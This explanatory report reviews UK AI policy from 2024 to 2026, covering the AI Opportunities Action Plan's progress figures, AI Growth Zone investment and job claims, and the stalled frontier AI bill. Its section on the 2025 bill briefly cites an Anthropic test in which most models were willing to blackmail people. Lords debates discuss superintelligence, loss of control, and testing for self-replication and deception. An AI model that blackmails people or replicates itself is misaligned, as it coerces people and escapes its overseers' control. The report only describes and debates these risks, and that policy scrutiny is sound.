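# UK AI policy in January and February 2026, one year after the AI Opportunities Action Plan

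## What the government had promised by the end of 2025

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators apply the laws they already enforce to firms and public bodies that use AI, and a government research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the most capable models with their developers' consent. Labour inherited this arrangement when it won the July 2024 general election. It wanted to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models and to use AI to grow the economy. To promote growth, the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan (the Action Plan) in January 2025, and a year later it said it had met 38 of the plan's 50 recommendations. Ministers also repeatedly promised a bill on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but they had not published its text by the end of 2025.

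### The pledge and the King's Speech

The economic chapter of Labour's 2024 manifesto, *Kickstart economic growth*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes. It did not name the companies, as the law firm Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) noted. Labour had given slightly more detail elsewhere. According to Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, the party meant to write the big developers' voluntary safety commitments into law and make frontier developers release their safety data. This would have been a real change, because the outgoing Conservative government had relied on the voluntary commitments and on existing regulators.

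The wording softened within weeks. A King's Speech opens a session of Parliament and lists the bills the government intends to bring. On 17 July 2024 King Charles told Parliament that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those working on the most powerful AI models. The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), puts the names of planned bills in square brackets after the promises they are meant to carry out. The Employment Rights Bill appears after the sentence just before the one on AI, but no bill appears after the AI sentence. The briefing notes listed no AI bill either, which the law firm Taylor Wessing found odd in *AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024). The promise was harder for MPs to enforce than a named bill, because the government could go on seeking legislation for years without breaking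 it.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said on 26 July 2024 that the government remained committed to AI legislation and promised to open a consultation on the proposals shortly, as the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney later recalled in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025).

### The Action Plan

That same month Kyle commissioned a plan for growth. He told MPs in *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (UK Parliament, 2025) that he had given the job to Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research. Clifford had co-founded the investment firm Entrepreneur First. The government published his plan and its response together on 13 January 2025.

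Clifford divided the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) into three parts. Thirty of the 50 recommendations concern foundations: computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. Nineteen concern adoption, above all in the public sector, where Clifford wanted officials to scan for promising uses, pilot them cheaply and scale up the ones that worked. The last part, on homegrown AI, makes one recommendation, to create a unit that would partner with private companies so that Britain would own a share of frontier AI rather than only buy it from abroad. Clifford argued that Britain risked more by not investing than by investing. If AI progress slowed, the country would still gain from using existing tools; if progress continued and Britain had not invested, other countries would make the important decisions.

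In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), ministers agreed to 47 of the plan's 50 recommendations and partly agreed to two, one on licensing British media archives as training data and one on visas for graduates of leading AI universities. They responded to the remaining recommendation, on copyright, only by saying that they had launched a consultation.

But the government agreed to some recommendations in terms that committed it to very little and left unclear what would count as keeping the promise. Clifford recommended that the state "procure smartly" from AI companies, and the government replied only that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then responsible for AI policy, would procure smartly. On faster purchasing, DSIT agreed to "scope and understand options", and the delivery date was for an update.

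The target for public computing was much firmer. The AI Research Resource is a group of publicly funded computers that researchers and start-ups can use for free, and Clifford wanted its capacity to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. Ministers accepted this target and promised, as a first step, a new supercomputer that would at least double capacity. The starting point was two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Neither Clifford nor the government stated their combined capacity in ExaFLOPs, the unit one would expect (an ExaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second), so a reader of the two documents could not work out what twenty times that capacity would be.

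In his footnotes, Clifford assumed that by 2030 a pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computing as it did when he wrote. If the government bought all of the new capacity at 2030 prices, twenty times the capacity would cost about two and a half times as much as the original. He also assumed that demand for AI computing would keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, demand would grow twentyfold in a little over two years, but the government had given itself until 2030 to expand capacity by that much. Clifford described the expansion as running to stand still, but on his own figures it looks too slow to keep up with demand.

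The most visible commitment was AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres, with help on planning permission and electricity supply. Ministers chose Culham, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, for the first zone, and hoped a private partner would start with 100 megawatts there and expand to 500. In the hearing published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025), Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, told MPs that the government had announced four zones by 3 December 2025.

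Clifford also thought it essential to settle quickly how Britain would regulate frontier models, and he wanted any regulation to protect the trust that AISI had built with developers. The government agreed. It said it would consult on legislation to address the critical risks of the next generation of models, and that it intended to put AISI on a statutory footing. It gave spring 2025 as the date for both, but by the end of the year it had done neither.

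### What already existed: AISI and the regulators

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of DSIT, and its researchers study what advanced models can do and how they might cause serious harm. Clifford credited it with being the first such institute to test frontier models before their release. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on security risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime, and that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. The change gave AISI no new powers. It is not a regulator and cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, under the commitments that Pinsent Masons described before the 2024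 election.

Clifford's worry about trust is a serious argument for keeping testing voluntary, since engineers who cooperate willingly may tell testers more than lawyers who comply with an order. But a company can withdraw its cooperation just when a test becomes inconvenient. There is also some evidence that companies were becoming less open. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2026) reports that AI companies' average score on a Stanford index of disclosure fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that only four of 13 companies had comprehensively evaluated the risks of their main model before releasing it. However, the index mainly measures public disclosure, and a company that publishes little may still show AISI a good deal.

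For AI less advanced than frontier models, British policy was to have existing regulators govern its use, with no general law covering the models themselves. The government restated this in a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, citing existing rules on data protection, competition and equality. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, issued a strategy on AI and biometrics in June 2025, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) reported. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, announced a sandbox in which firms could experiment with AI, and by December it was working with major firms on live tests of systems they were ready to use.

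Under this policy, responsibility falls mostly on the user of an AI system. If a bank's AI discriminates against loan applicants, the bank has to answer for it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, accepted before a UK Parliament committee in February 2026 that the same applies to government departments. He also said AISI complements the regulators because it studies models before anyone deploys them. Clifford thought the approach was a national strength, but he feared that regulators would be too cautious. He suggested that ministers might one day need a central body that could override sector rules to license trials of AI products.

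The policy works best where an AI system is used for a specific purpose in an industry that already has a regulator. It offers much less protection against dangerous capabilities that a model has before any firm uses it. Labour had designed its bill to address those capabilities.

### The bill in 2025

The bill was originally short and would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing, which most of the leading ones were already doing voluntarily. The government had been expected to introduce it before Christmas 2024, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. In February 2025, Labour sources told The Guardian that it would not appear before the summer. One senior source said that there were still "no hard proposals", while another believed that a draft had been ready before Christmas and that ministers had held it back because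 it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports both accounts.

The sources also attributed the delay to ministers' wish to stay in step with Donald Trump's new administration. Vice President JD Vance had just attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at the AI summit in Paris, and TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* discussed his speech alongside the British delay. At the same summit, Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration that some 60 governments had endorsed. Britain's stated reasons suggest that it was not deferring to Washington. A government spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, the Law Gazette reported. The evidence for American influence on the bill therefore comes mainly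 from unnamed Labour sources. They were in a position to know, and the fear of losing American investment fits with the government's other efforts to attract data centres.

Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reports that in June Kyle decided he wanted a wider bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. Sources thought that session might open in May 2026. The official reason for waiting was that a broader law takes longer to write. That is true, but including copyright also made the bill harder to pass quickly, because publishers, musicians and the Daily Mail were already campaigning against the government's plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work. A narrow testing duty for a handful of firms had little to do with that dispute.

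When Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, critics listed what the government had not yet delivered. Olney complained that DSIT had produced neither a bill nor the consultation Kyle had promised, and that when she asked for a date she received a general statement about working with regulators. She noted that the science minister, Lord Vallance, had that summer repeated Kyle's assurance of July 2024 word for word. She wanted ministers to put AISI into statute with powers over the most advanced systems, and quoted Kyle's own warning that losing control of such systems "would be catastrophic". Olney also cited a test by the AI company Anthropic in which most models were willing to blackmail people. The scenario was staged, so the test is little evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Her argument from Kyle's own words is harder to answer, because a minister who believes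 the danger is that grave needs a good reason to leave testing voluntary.

Ministers stopped giving dates for an AI bill, and on 17 November a minister in the Lords declined to confirm the timing of any bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). On 3 December Kendall told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that growth was her first priority. Her officials had found that the Online Safety Act, drafted before AI chatbots became mainstream, did not cover all of them. She said she would close the gap with a new law if she had to. Such a law would protect children and other chatbot users, but it would not require anyone to hand a frontier model to AISI.

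Politico's Tom Bristow reported that month that the AI bill now looked very unlikely, and Influence, a public relations trade magazine, called it scrapped in a headline. Bristow reported that ministers would instead rely on the Online Safety Act, an amendment on child sexual abuse material to the crime and policing bill, and AISI's continuing work. None of these would create an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, for which polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found strong public support. The government had not officially cancelled the bill, and said in the written answer that restated its policy on regulators that it "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions".

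## The January 2026 progress report and what its figures measured

On 29 January 2026 the UK government published a progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (the One Year On report), saying it had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions. The same day it launched a public dashboard that showed the plan as 76% complete. Number 10's data science team built the dashboard, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. Ministers had made the commitments in their January 2025 response to the plan. Some were vaguely worded, so a department could meet them without changing much.

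### What the government counted as met

According to *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), a response from the technology industry's trade association, techUK, the dashboard showed most progress on computing plans, skills programmes, new institutions and the designation of AI Growth Zones. Ministers can designate a zone before anything is built there.

The main achievement of the Sovereign AI Unit, the investment body Clifford had recommended, was a budget of up to £500 million. Ministers planned to start its main investing phase in April. So far it had made smaller grants, including £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium that collects data for drug discovery. AI diagnostics, by contrast, were already in daily use in the NHS. The government said it had hit its target for spreading the tools nationally, and hospitals were using AI on a third of chest X-rays. The 76% figure counts a chosen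 site, a budget and a working hospital service equally, so it is a reasonable count of the tasks officials had finished but a poor measure of how much had changed for anyone else.

The government did badly on regulation, meeting only half of its commitments by the count of the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), which graded the whole plan "a solid C". One unfinished item was the AI Growth Lab, a proposed sandbox for every industry, in which officials would supervise AI products that existing rules hold back. By January the government had only asked for evidence on how the lab should work. Some regulators had moved faster on their own. The medicines regulator, for instance, had opened a second phase of its sandbox, for AI that takes doctors' notes or suggests diagnoses.

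The government had not started the action on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material, which AI companies rely on for training. Clifford wanted British rules to be at least as competitive as the EU's. Another law firm's summary, CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), says the dashboard listed this work as yet to begin. Influence's *January AI policy update* (2026) describes the whole remaining 24% of the plan as in progress, although this action had not begun. Lewis Silkin gave ministers a possible justification for the delay, which was that the EU's own position was shifting, so Britain had no fixed standard to match. In its copyright consultation, the government had favoured letting owners opt out of AI training. When it reported on that consultation in March 2026, the outcome was further consultation for what Lewis Silkin called an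 indefinite period.

The other unfinished actions included expanding AI pilots nationwide, building AI into everyday public services and helping small firms adopt it. techUK counted these among the actions most closely tied to real-world impact. The unfinished quarter of the plan therefore held much of what people outside Whitehall would have noticed. MLex, a regulatory news service, concluded that regulators and government were falling behind on parts of their adoption aims.

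### Investment and jobs

The day before the report came out, Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, credited four AI Growth Zones with £100 billion of investment and more than 10,000 jobs. In the One Year On report, the government credited five zones with more than 15,000 jobs but £28.2 billion of investment, less than a third of Kendall's figure.

The two totals measure different things. The £100 billion comes from DSIT's November 2025 policy paper, *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, where it is an upper limit on the additional investment that a package of reforms might bring to the whole programme. Kendall presented it as what four existing zones would generate. DSIT called slow grid connections the biggest obstacle to the zones, and planned to reserve grid capacity for them and give them priority when other projects dropped out of the queue. It also promised data centres in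 Scottish zones up to £24 off each megawatt-hour of electricity, with smaller discounts in Cumbria and the North East, starting no earlier than April 2027. DSIT thought the reforms together could bring power to a site up to five years sooner.

The £28.2 billion looks like a sum of individual announcements. The investment firm Blackstone committed £10 billion to a site near Blyth, according to the North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*. The UK Government (2025) wrote in a November 2025 letter that it expected about £10 billion of private investment in South Wales. The written statement that designated the fifth zone, the UK Government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026), gave a figure of £8.2 billion for Lanarkshire. These three figures add up to £28.2 billion. If officials reached the total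 this way, it includes nothing for Culham or North Wales.

They would also, rightly, have left out a further £20 billion that ministers had advertised for the North East. DSIT later explained in a freedom of information response that this was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. The response appears in *Zoned by the Applicants*, a post by EuropeanPowell (2026), a blogger who advised on the campaign report behind the request.

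The government's infographic gave another total, £68 billion "pledged since January 2025". The government attributed this figure to DSIT analysis and did not break it down. If it includes the £28.2 billion, nearly £40 billion of the pledges were for projects outside the zones. Later government figures for the zones also varied. On 18 March, Kendall told MPs that the five zones were unlocking £40 billion, according to Westminster Brief. In a 22 May answer for the government in the Lords, *AI Growth Zones*, Lloyd (2026) said companies had committed over £28 billion to the same five.

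The job figures are weaker still. The government claimed "more than 15,000" jobs in the One Year On report but expected "up to 15,000" in its written statement of the same day. Foxglove, a campaign group working with the Financial Times, traced the sources of some of the job numbers. Ministers had promised 4,000 jobs at the data centre complex near Blyth and attributed the number to Northumberland County Council, but the council said it came from QTS, the company seeking permission to build. DSIT then produced its figure of 5,000 jobs for South Wales by "conservatively scaling" projections for the same complex. EuropeanPowell reports that DSIT also scaled down the North East's figure to get 3,400 for Lanarkshire, and that only North Wales had an outside estimate, from the consultancy Oxford Economics.

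Developers know how many people they employ, so QTS's estimate may be right. But QTS had an interest in a large number, and any error in its estimate carried over to the figures for South Wales and Lanarkshire. The government had advertised the North East zone with a headline figure of 5,000 jobs. A minister's breakdown gave 1,600 direct jobs, of which 1,200 would be in construction, leaving 400 people to run ten data centres.

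### Computing power and skills

The computing figures are easier to check. By the government's count, public AI computing capacity grew from 2 ExaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025, and the target for 2030 is 420. Because the target is twenty times the 2025 figure, the promised twentyfold expansion does not include the tenfold growth of 2025, which must have come mainly from switching on Isambard-AI. Clifford had also treated Isambard-AI as part of the starting point. To reach the target, capacity would have to grow by about 80% a year for five years.

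As the next step, the government promised to increase the Cambridge supercomputer's capacity sixfold for £36 million. Even if Cambridge had held all of the UK's 2 ExaFLOPs in 2024, that would raise the national total to only about 31 ExaFLOPs, or 7% of the target, so most of the expansion has to come from elsewhere. The government had committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh and earmarked up to £250 million for cloud computing. Kendall said in her speech that the twentyfold expansion was backed by £1 billion, while the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave the figure as £2 billion in his foreword to the report, and neither explained the difference.

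The government measured progress towards its target for training workers by counting courses. Companies working with it had delivered more than a million AI courses since June 2025, and the goal was to train 10 million workers by 2030, a target Kendall had just raised from 7.5 million. At the early pace, the programme would deliver roughly 10 million courses by the end of 2030. That would meet the goal only if nobody took a second course and everyone who started one learned something useful. The beginners' courses Kendall described take six weeks, so there is good reason to encourage people to take another, but each person who does makes the number of courses a less accurate measure of workers trained.

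### The case for a race on adoption

Kendall argued that Britain should compete on adoption, meaning how widely and deeply people and firms use AI, and become the fastest adopter in the G7, rather than try to build more data centres than the United States or China. She said the countries that gained most from earlier industrial revolutions were those that spread a technology furthest through their economies, not simply those that invented it. She compared the strategy with British Olympic funding, which was concentrated on the strongest sports after Britain won a single gold medal in 1996 and helped it win 29 in 2012. For AI, she would concentrate on life sciences, financial services, defence, robotics and clean energy.

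This is a sensible strategy for a country that cannot match American spending, and it makes the public service results more important than the billions pledged for buildings. Those results were real but uneven. AI had assisted with 2.4 million NHS chest X-rays, and Kendall said the health service was using AI to halve the treatment time for stroke patients. A new tool had cut the time to spot fraud risks by 80%, and others scanned 25,000 letters to the government a day to find vulnerable people. Minute, which writes up meetings, had reached 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities, an average of about 45 in each. The government had only announced trials of AI tutoring, which was intended for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils.

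The X-ray figure, the best known of these, measures how much the tools are used. The government said they were speeding up diagnoses, but it did not publish alongside the figure how many patients got a diagnosis sooner or how often the software was wrong, both of which a doctor would want to know before calling the programme a success.

Government research released that week found that only one in six firms used AI, according to Influence. techUK described the uptake as cautious, uneven and concentrated on narrow, off-the-shelf uses. It supported the plan but said its success would depend less on how many actions officials completed than on whether organisations deployed AI at scale.

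*The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* (Li, 2026) was harsher. Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, argued that dashboards record inputs, such as money allocated and programmes launched, but not whether Britain's growth is changing. He also attacked the emphasis on training. He argued that firms hold back because nobody can tell them who is liable when an AI system fails or how to prove that it is safe, and that better training does not resolve either problem. Li offered little data for this diagnosis, but it fits the dashboard, where regulation was among the areas furthest behind.

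Start-ups had a different complaint, about money. Two weeks before the report, City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) published figures from the Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young technology companies. Leading British AI firms had raised £20.2 billion, of which the state had supplied £456.5 million, or just over 2%. The coalition wanted ministers to put more behind companies that build applications of AI, where it thought Britain already led. Its members would benefit from such funding, but the figures still help show the scale of the Sovereign AI Unit. If the unit spends its full £500 million, it will spend more than the state had previously put into all these firms.

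The government had a fair reply on timing, since no plan would have changed national productivity in twelve months. In a December 2025 letter to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published by UK Parliament, Kendall wrote that the benefits of investing in technology can take years and sometimes decades to appear. She also told the committee that DSIT would track the extent of responsible AI adoption across government, which is closer to what Li was asking for than a tally of completed actions. Critics could reasonably ask why the tally was the headline figure.

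### The promises for spring

The One Year On report also set dates for upcoming work. The Cambridge upgrade was due in spring 2026, although ministers had committed only "to procure" it in their written statement. Every council would also be able to use Extract by spring. The tool turns old planning documents into usable data and takes about two minutes to pull the key information from each. The Sovereign AI Unit would begin its next phase in April under James Wise, a partner at the investment firm Balderton Capital. Kendall had promised it "maximum autonomy" as a standalone team so that it could move as fast as the companies it backed. An AI tool to help planning officers decide applications would be in regional trials by May and ready for national use in 2027. The first aim was to halve the time the simplest applications take.

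The January report alone does not establish whether any of these was delivered or missed. Meeting the deadline would also prove more in some cases than in others. Researchers can use a working supercomputer at once, but a council with access to Extract may never use it, and a regional trial can start on time and find that the tool does not work. The planning tool is the most interesting of them because the government set a target for results that anyone can later check, a 50% cut in processing time.

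### What happened to the data centres

City AM reported that by the Action Plan's first anniversary, builders had started preparing the ground at only one of the four zones then announced, and developers elsewhere were waiting eight to ten years for a grid connection. In May, Lloyd told the Lords that delivery was under way "across multiple sites" but didn't name them.

The Guardian spent much of 2026 investigating the big investment announcements, including deals from before the Action Plan. It called many of them "phantom investments", a charge that the trade publication Capacity also reported. Briefly's *Revealed*, a summary of the investigation, says that one investment of £1.9 billion had no contract behind it. A second Briefly summary, *Missing money, shipped chips and a 350,000% profit*, explains that the totals also mislead because much of the money buys Nvidia chips, which the investors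 install in British data centres and rent out, partly to American companies. Very little of that spending has to reach the British economy. In 2024 the American company CoreWeave and the government announced a £1 billion investment that would bring two new data centres, which were never built. CoreWeave is also a partner in the £8.2 billion Lanarkshire zone.

Ministers had said that on-site renewable energy would power up to 500 megawatts of computing in Lanarkshire. According to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026), the Guardian reported in July that the developers had misrepresented their plans for powering the site, which would need about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. Morning Star's *Renewables case for AI data centres built on 'bunk'* (2026) covered the same findings. They matter for the government's total because Lanarkshire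 supplies more than a quarter of the £28.2 billion.

The clearest failure was at Loughton in Essex, where the British company Nscale planned a £2 billion data centre and what it billed as the country's largest AI supercomputer. The Guardian found a scaffolding yard on the site. It also found that OpenAI had announced Stargate UK, its project with Nscale and Nvidia, without visiting one of the main locations (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). By October, Nscale could not get enough electricity from the grid and faced years of delay (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*). Later that month, the opening had slipped to the 2030s and Microsoft, the main customer, had pulled out (Slashdot, 2026, *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays*).

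Loughton is not in an AI Growth Zone, so its collapse does not reduce the £28.2 billion. If anything, it supports DSIT's view that the grid is the main obstacle and that favoured sites need help with it. It is less clear that designation attracts new projects. EuropeanPowell notes that ten large data centres in the North East had planning permission six months before ministers declared the zone, and that nobody was planning others. In that case, the government gave zone status to a scheme that was already going ahead.

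In *The Guardian’s data centre reporting is needlessly hysterical*, O'Malley (2026), a journalist who favours building more data centres, called the newspaper's claims "not exactly wrong" but said they lacked important context. This criticism concerns emphasis and does not refute the Guardian's findings about the missing contract and the scaffolding yard. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, mapped the sector and found that much of Britain's existing capacity sits unused. If so, announcing more capacity is a poor measure of progress in the race on adoption that Kendall wanted to win.

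The same month, the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption examined who had shaped the zones. Its report, *Zoned Out* (2026), found that businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers met no environmental organisations and only two community groups, both after deciding to designate the groups' areas. This may help explain why no one in government stopped a developer's job estimate from Northumberland being reused in Wales and Scotland. The group wanted a halt to new zones and data centres until the government had set strict criteria for them.

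In November the growth minister said that data centres would go ahead as "essential infrastructure", according to *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026). *Britain’s Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026) describes mounting opposition from people who would live next to them.

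## The missing frontier AI bill

In January and February 2026, MPs and peers repeatedly asked ministers what had happened to the frontier AI bill. No minister gave a date for it or said the government had dropped it.

### Who could stop a dangerous model

One MP asked whether the government could delay or ban the release of a frontier model if AISI judged that it posed a serious risk of helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kanishka Narayan replied on 14 January, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, that laws for particular sectors give powers to act on serious risks. He cited the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and legislation on chemical and biological incidents, but he named no power to stop a release.

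Neither of his examples would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. If the government refuses to buy a model, everyone else can still use it. Weapons laws apply to people who try to make a nerve agent or a pathogen, and by then they already have the model. In practice, AISI would warn the developer, and the developer would decide whether to release it. Most developers would probably listen, because no company wants to have helped a terrorist, but ministers would have no remedy if one did not.

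Five days later, Narayan declined to give a timetable for the bill, repeating that the government does not speculate about future sessions of Parliament. On 14 January he had said that AI should be regulated at the point of use, but in Parallel Parliament's text of the 19 January answer he said this only of "the vast majority of AI systems", a phrase he used again on 23 February. The new wording left room for an exception, most obviously for frontier models, because Labour had promised to regulate their developers directly.

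### Superintelligence in the Lords

Peers questioned ministers about advanced AI on five days between 8 January and 3 February, and spent much of the time on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all tasks. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, had briefed or supported at least four of the speakers. The debates are therefore better evidence of an effective campaign than of how worried peers were in general. But peers from different parties shared the worry. The Conservative Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first debate, and Labour's Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the fullest, on the day the government published the One Year On report.

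Hunt wanted Britain to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He argued that each AI company was racing because its competitors were, and that no country, including the United States and China, had an interest in losing control of its own military systems. He said governments had signed nuclear and chemical weapons treaties in equally tense times. He also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said he would back a pause if other companies and countries joined.

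Hunt was right to look for an agreement, which is the natural way out of a race that nobody can leave on their own. His precedents are weaker, because governments that gave up chemical weapons gave up something of limited use to them, whereas many governments expect advanced AI to make them rich. Hassabis also risks little by making his offer while nobody expects its condition to be met.

Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and crossbencher, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, but did not explain why in the four minutes he had. The Conservative Lord Markham offered a reason, saying that North Korea got nuclear weapons even though enriching uranium takes huge, visible plants. He said superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, even for a group like al-Qaeda.

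This is doubtful for the near future. Three weeks earlier, in another debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Goldsmith had pointed out that the most advanced systems depend on chips made with scarce, specialised machines and installed in massive data centres. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. Markham's worry becomes more serious as computing gets cheaper, because inspectors would have to look for smaller sites.

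Markham also warned against constraining Britain with a unilateral moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed. Baroness Neville-Jones, another Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but raised a better objection, that the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president and would probably obstruct anyone who tried. She concluded that Britain should act at home, by requiring researchers to tell the government what they were working on and companies to report how they used AI, subject to audit.

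### An ethics commission or compulsory tests

Baroness Harding, also a Conservative, proposed a commission on what advanced AI should be allowed to do. She based the idea on the inquiry into embryo research that the philosopher Mary Warnock led from 1982 to 1984. Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days, and the limit has lasted 40 years. Harding said that AISI's studies of what models do cannot settle what they ought to do. She raised the idea again on 26 January. According to Westminster Brief's record, the minister answered that AISI looks at the science and its implications and publishes its findings, which did not address her question of what models ought to do.

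But the precedent has two problems. First, Parliament took until 1990, eight years after Warnock's inquiry began, to turn her proposals into law. Fairfax thought there might be only five years left to act on superintelligence, and Baroness Cass feared there were fewer. Second, Warnock was writing rules for laboratories in Britain, whereas a British commission on AI would mostly be judging American and Chinese companies. Putting its conclusions into effect would require either a law on what those companies could sell in Britain or an agreement with other governments.

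Tarassenko supported the commission but asked the government to consult in the meantime on regulating general-purpose AI, including the pros and cons of putting AISI on a statutory footing and legally requiring companies to open their models for testing. The government had promised largely the same consultation for spring 2025 but had not yet held it.

Compulsory testing would give AISI guaranteed access, which it lacks. It would not by itself answer the question Narayan faced on 14 January, because someone would still need the power to act when a tester finds a dangerous model. Clifford also worries that compulsion would make companies less open. Neither difficulty is a reason to avoid a consultation, which is the usual way to find out how companies would behave and what powers a regulator would need.

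Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government on 29 January, said AISI's close work with AI companies had let it test more than 30 models and that "we think this is the best way to proceed". She said the government was prepared to take further action but could not speculate on legislation. She gave Tarassenko no date for a consultation and did not say whether Britain would support or oppose a moratorium. She argued more broadly that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI, because it matters who builds the models. Competitiveness could plausibly give Britain influence, but it offered little protection in the short term because British companies do not make the leading models, as her colleague Lord Leong had acknowledged on 8 January.

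The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones made the sharpest attack on regulation at the point of use. He argued that controlling the use of AI sector by sector will not work if a system becomes more intelligent than its regulator in every field. On 8 January, he had asked whether the policy gave developers of general-purpose AI a free pass. Leong replied that the government had to decide whether to regulate infrastructure, data or models, and that he personally thought one bill covering everything would be very difficult. He may well have been right, but the manifesto had promised rules for a handful of companies, and the idea of a wider bill had come from ministers.

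Leong's other answers were less precise. On 22 January he told peers that the government was ensuring AISI did "all the necessary tests" before companies rolled out any products, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). However, AISI can test only what developers choose to give it. Earl Russell asked that day how ministers would keep meaningful human control over autonomous systems, and Leong responded by mentioning the moon landing, Henry Ford and the £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit.

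On 3 February Leong said the institute had run more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months, against "clear red lines" that included self-replication and deception. Four weeks earlier he had given the same figure for the total number of frontier models it had tested. He did not explain what would happen if a model crossed a red line. Viscount Colville asked whether Britain might copy a Californian requirement for developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk before release. Leong replied by listing investment, skills training and support for small firms (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He also said the government would legislate "where necessary", but made no specific commitment.

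### Laws on deepfakes and chatbots

Ministers moved much faster on sexual images. In early January people were using Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. On 19 January Narayan told Parliament that the government was signing an order to bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent. Ministers could act quickly because Parliament had already passed the offence. They also promised to make it a crime to supply "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. In February, according to Parallel Parliament, Narayan cited another planned offence, in the Crime and Policing Bill, covering AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material.

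The last two offences depart from regulation at the point of use because they apply to the tool as well as to the person who misuses it. But the nudification offence covers only tools specifically designed to make non-consensual images, and Grok is a general-purpose chatbot. The part of the response aimed at companies may therefore not cover the scandal that prompted it. A person who uses Grok to make such an image can still commit the creation offence.

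The government's review of chatbots under the Online Safety Act was meant to deal with the services themselves. Narayan gave no result in January, and on 23 February he said ministers were still examining what further measures might be needed. Leong told peers that for chatbots the Act already covered, the communications regulator Ofcom could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its revenue, whichever was greater. A company that failed to protect a child could face such a fine, but Narayan had named no penalty for releasing a model against AISI's advice.

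These laws were worthwhile, and they were easier to write than a frontier AI bill because the victims were identifiable and the harm had already happened. The laws did not give AISI access to any model.

### From the King's Speech to the committee's ten gaps

The King's Speech opened a new session of Parliament on 13 May 2026, so ministers could no longer say they were waiting for one. The government's programme included a Regulating for Growth Bill but no frontier AI bill.

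Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer and abolished DSIT. In July, Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that an urgent question about the change had put the new administration under pressure to explain its funding and strategy for AI and science. Burnham promoted Narayan, the AI minister, to a role in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, with the right to attend Cabinet, but there was still no AI bill.

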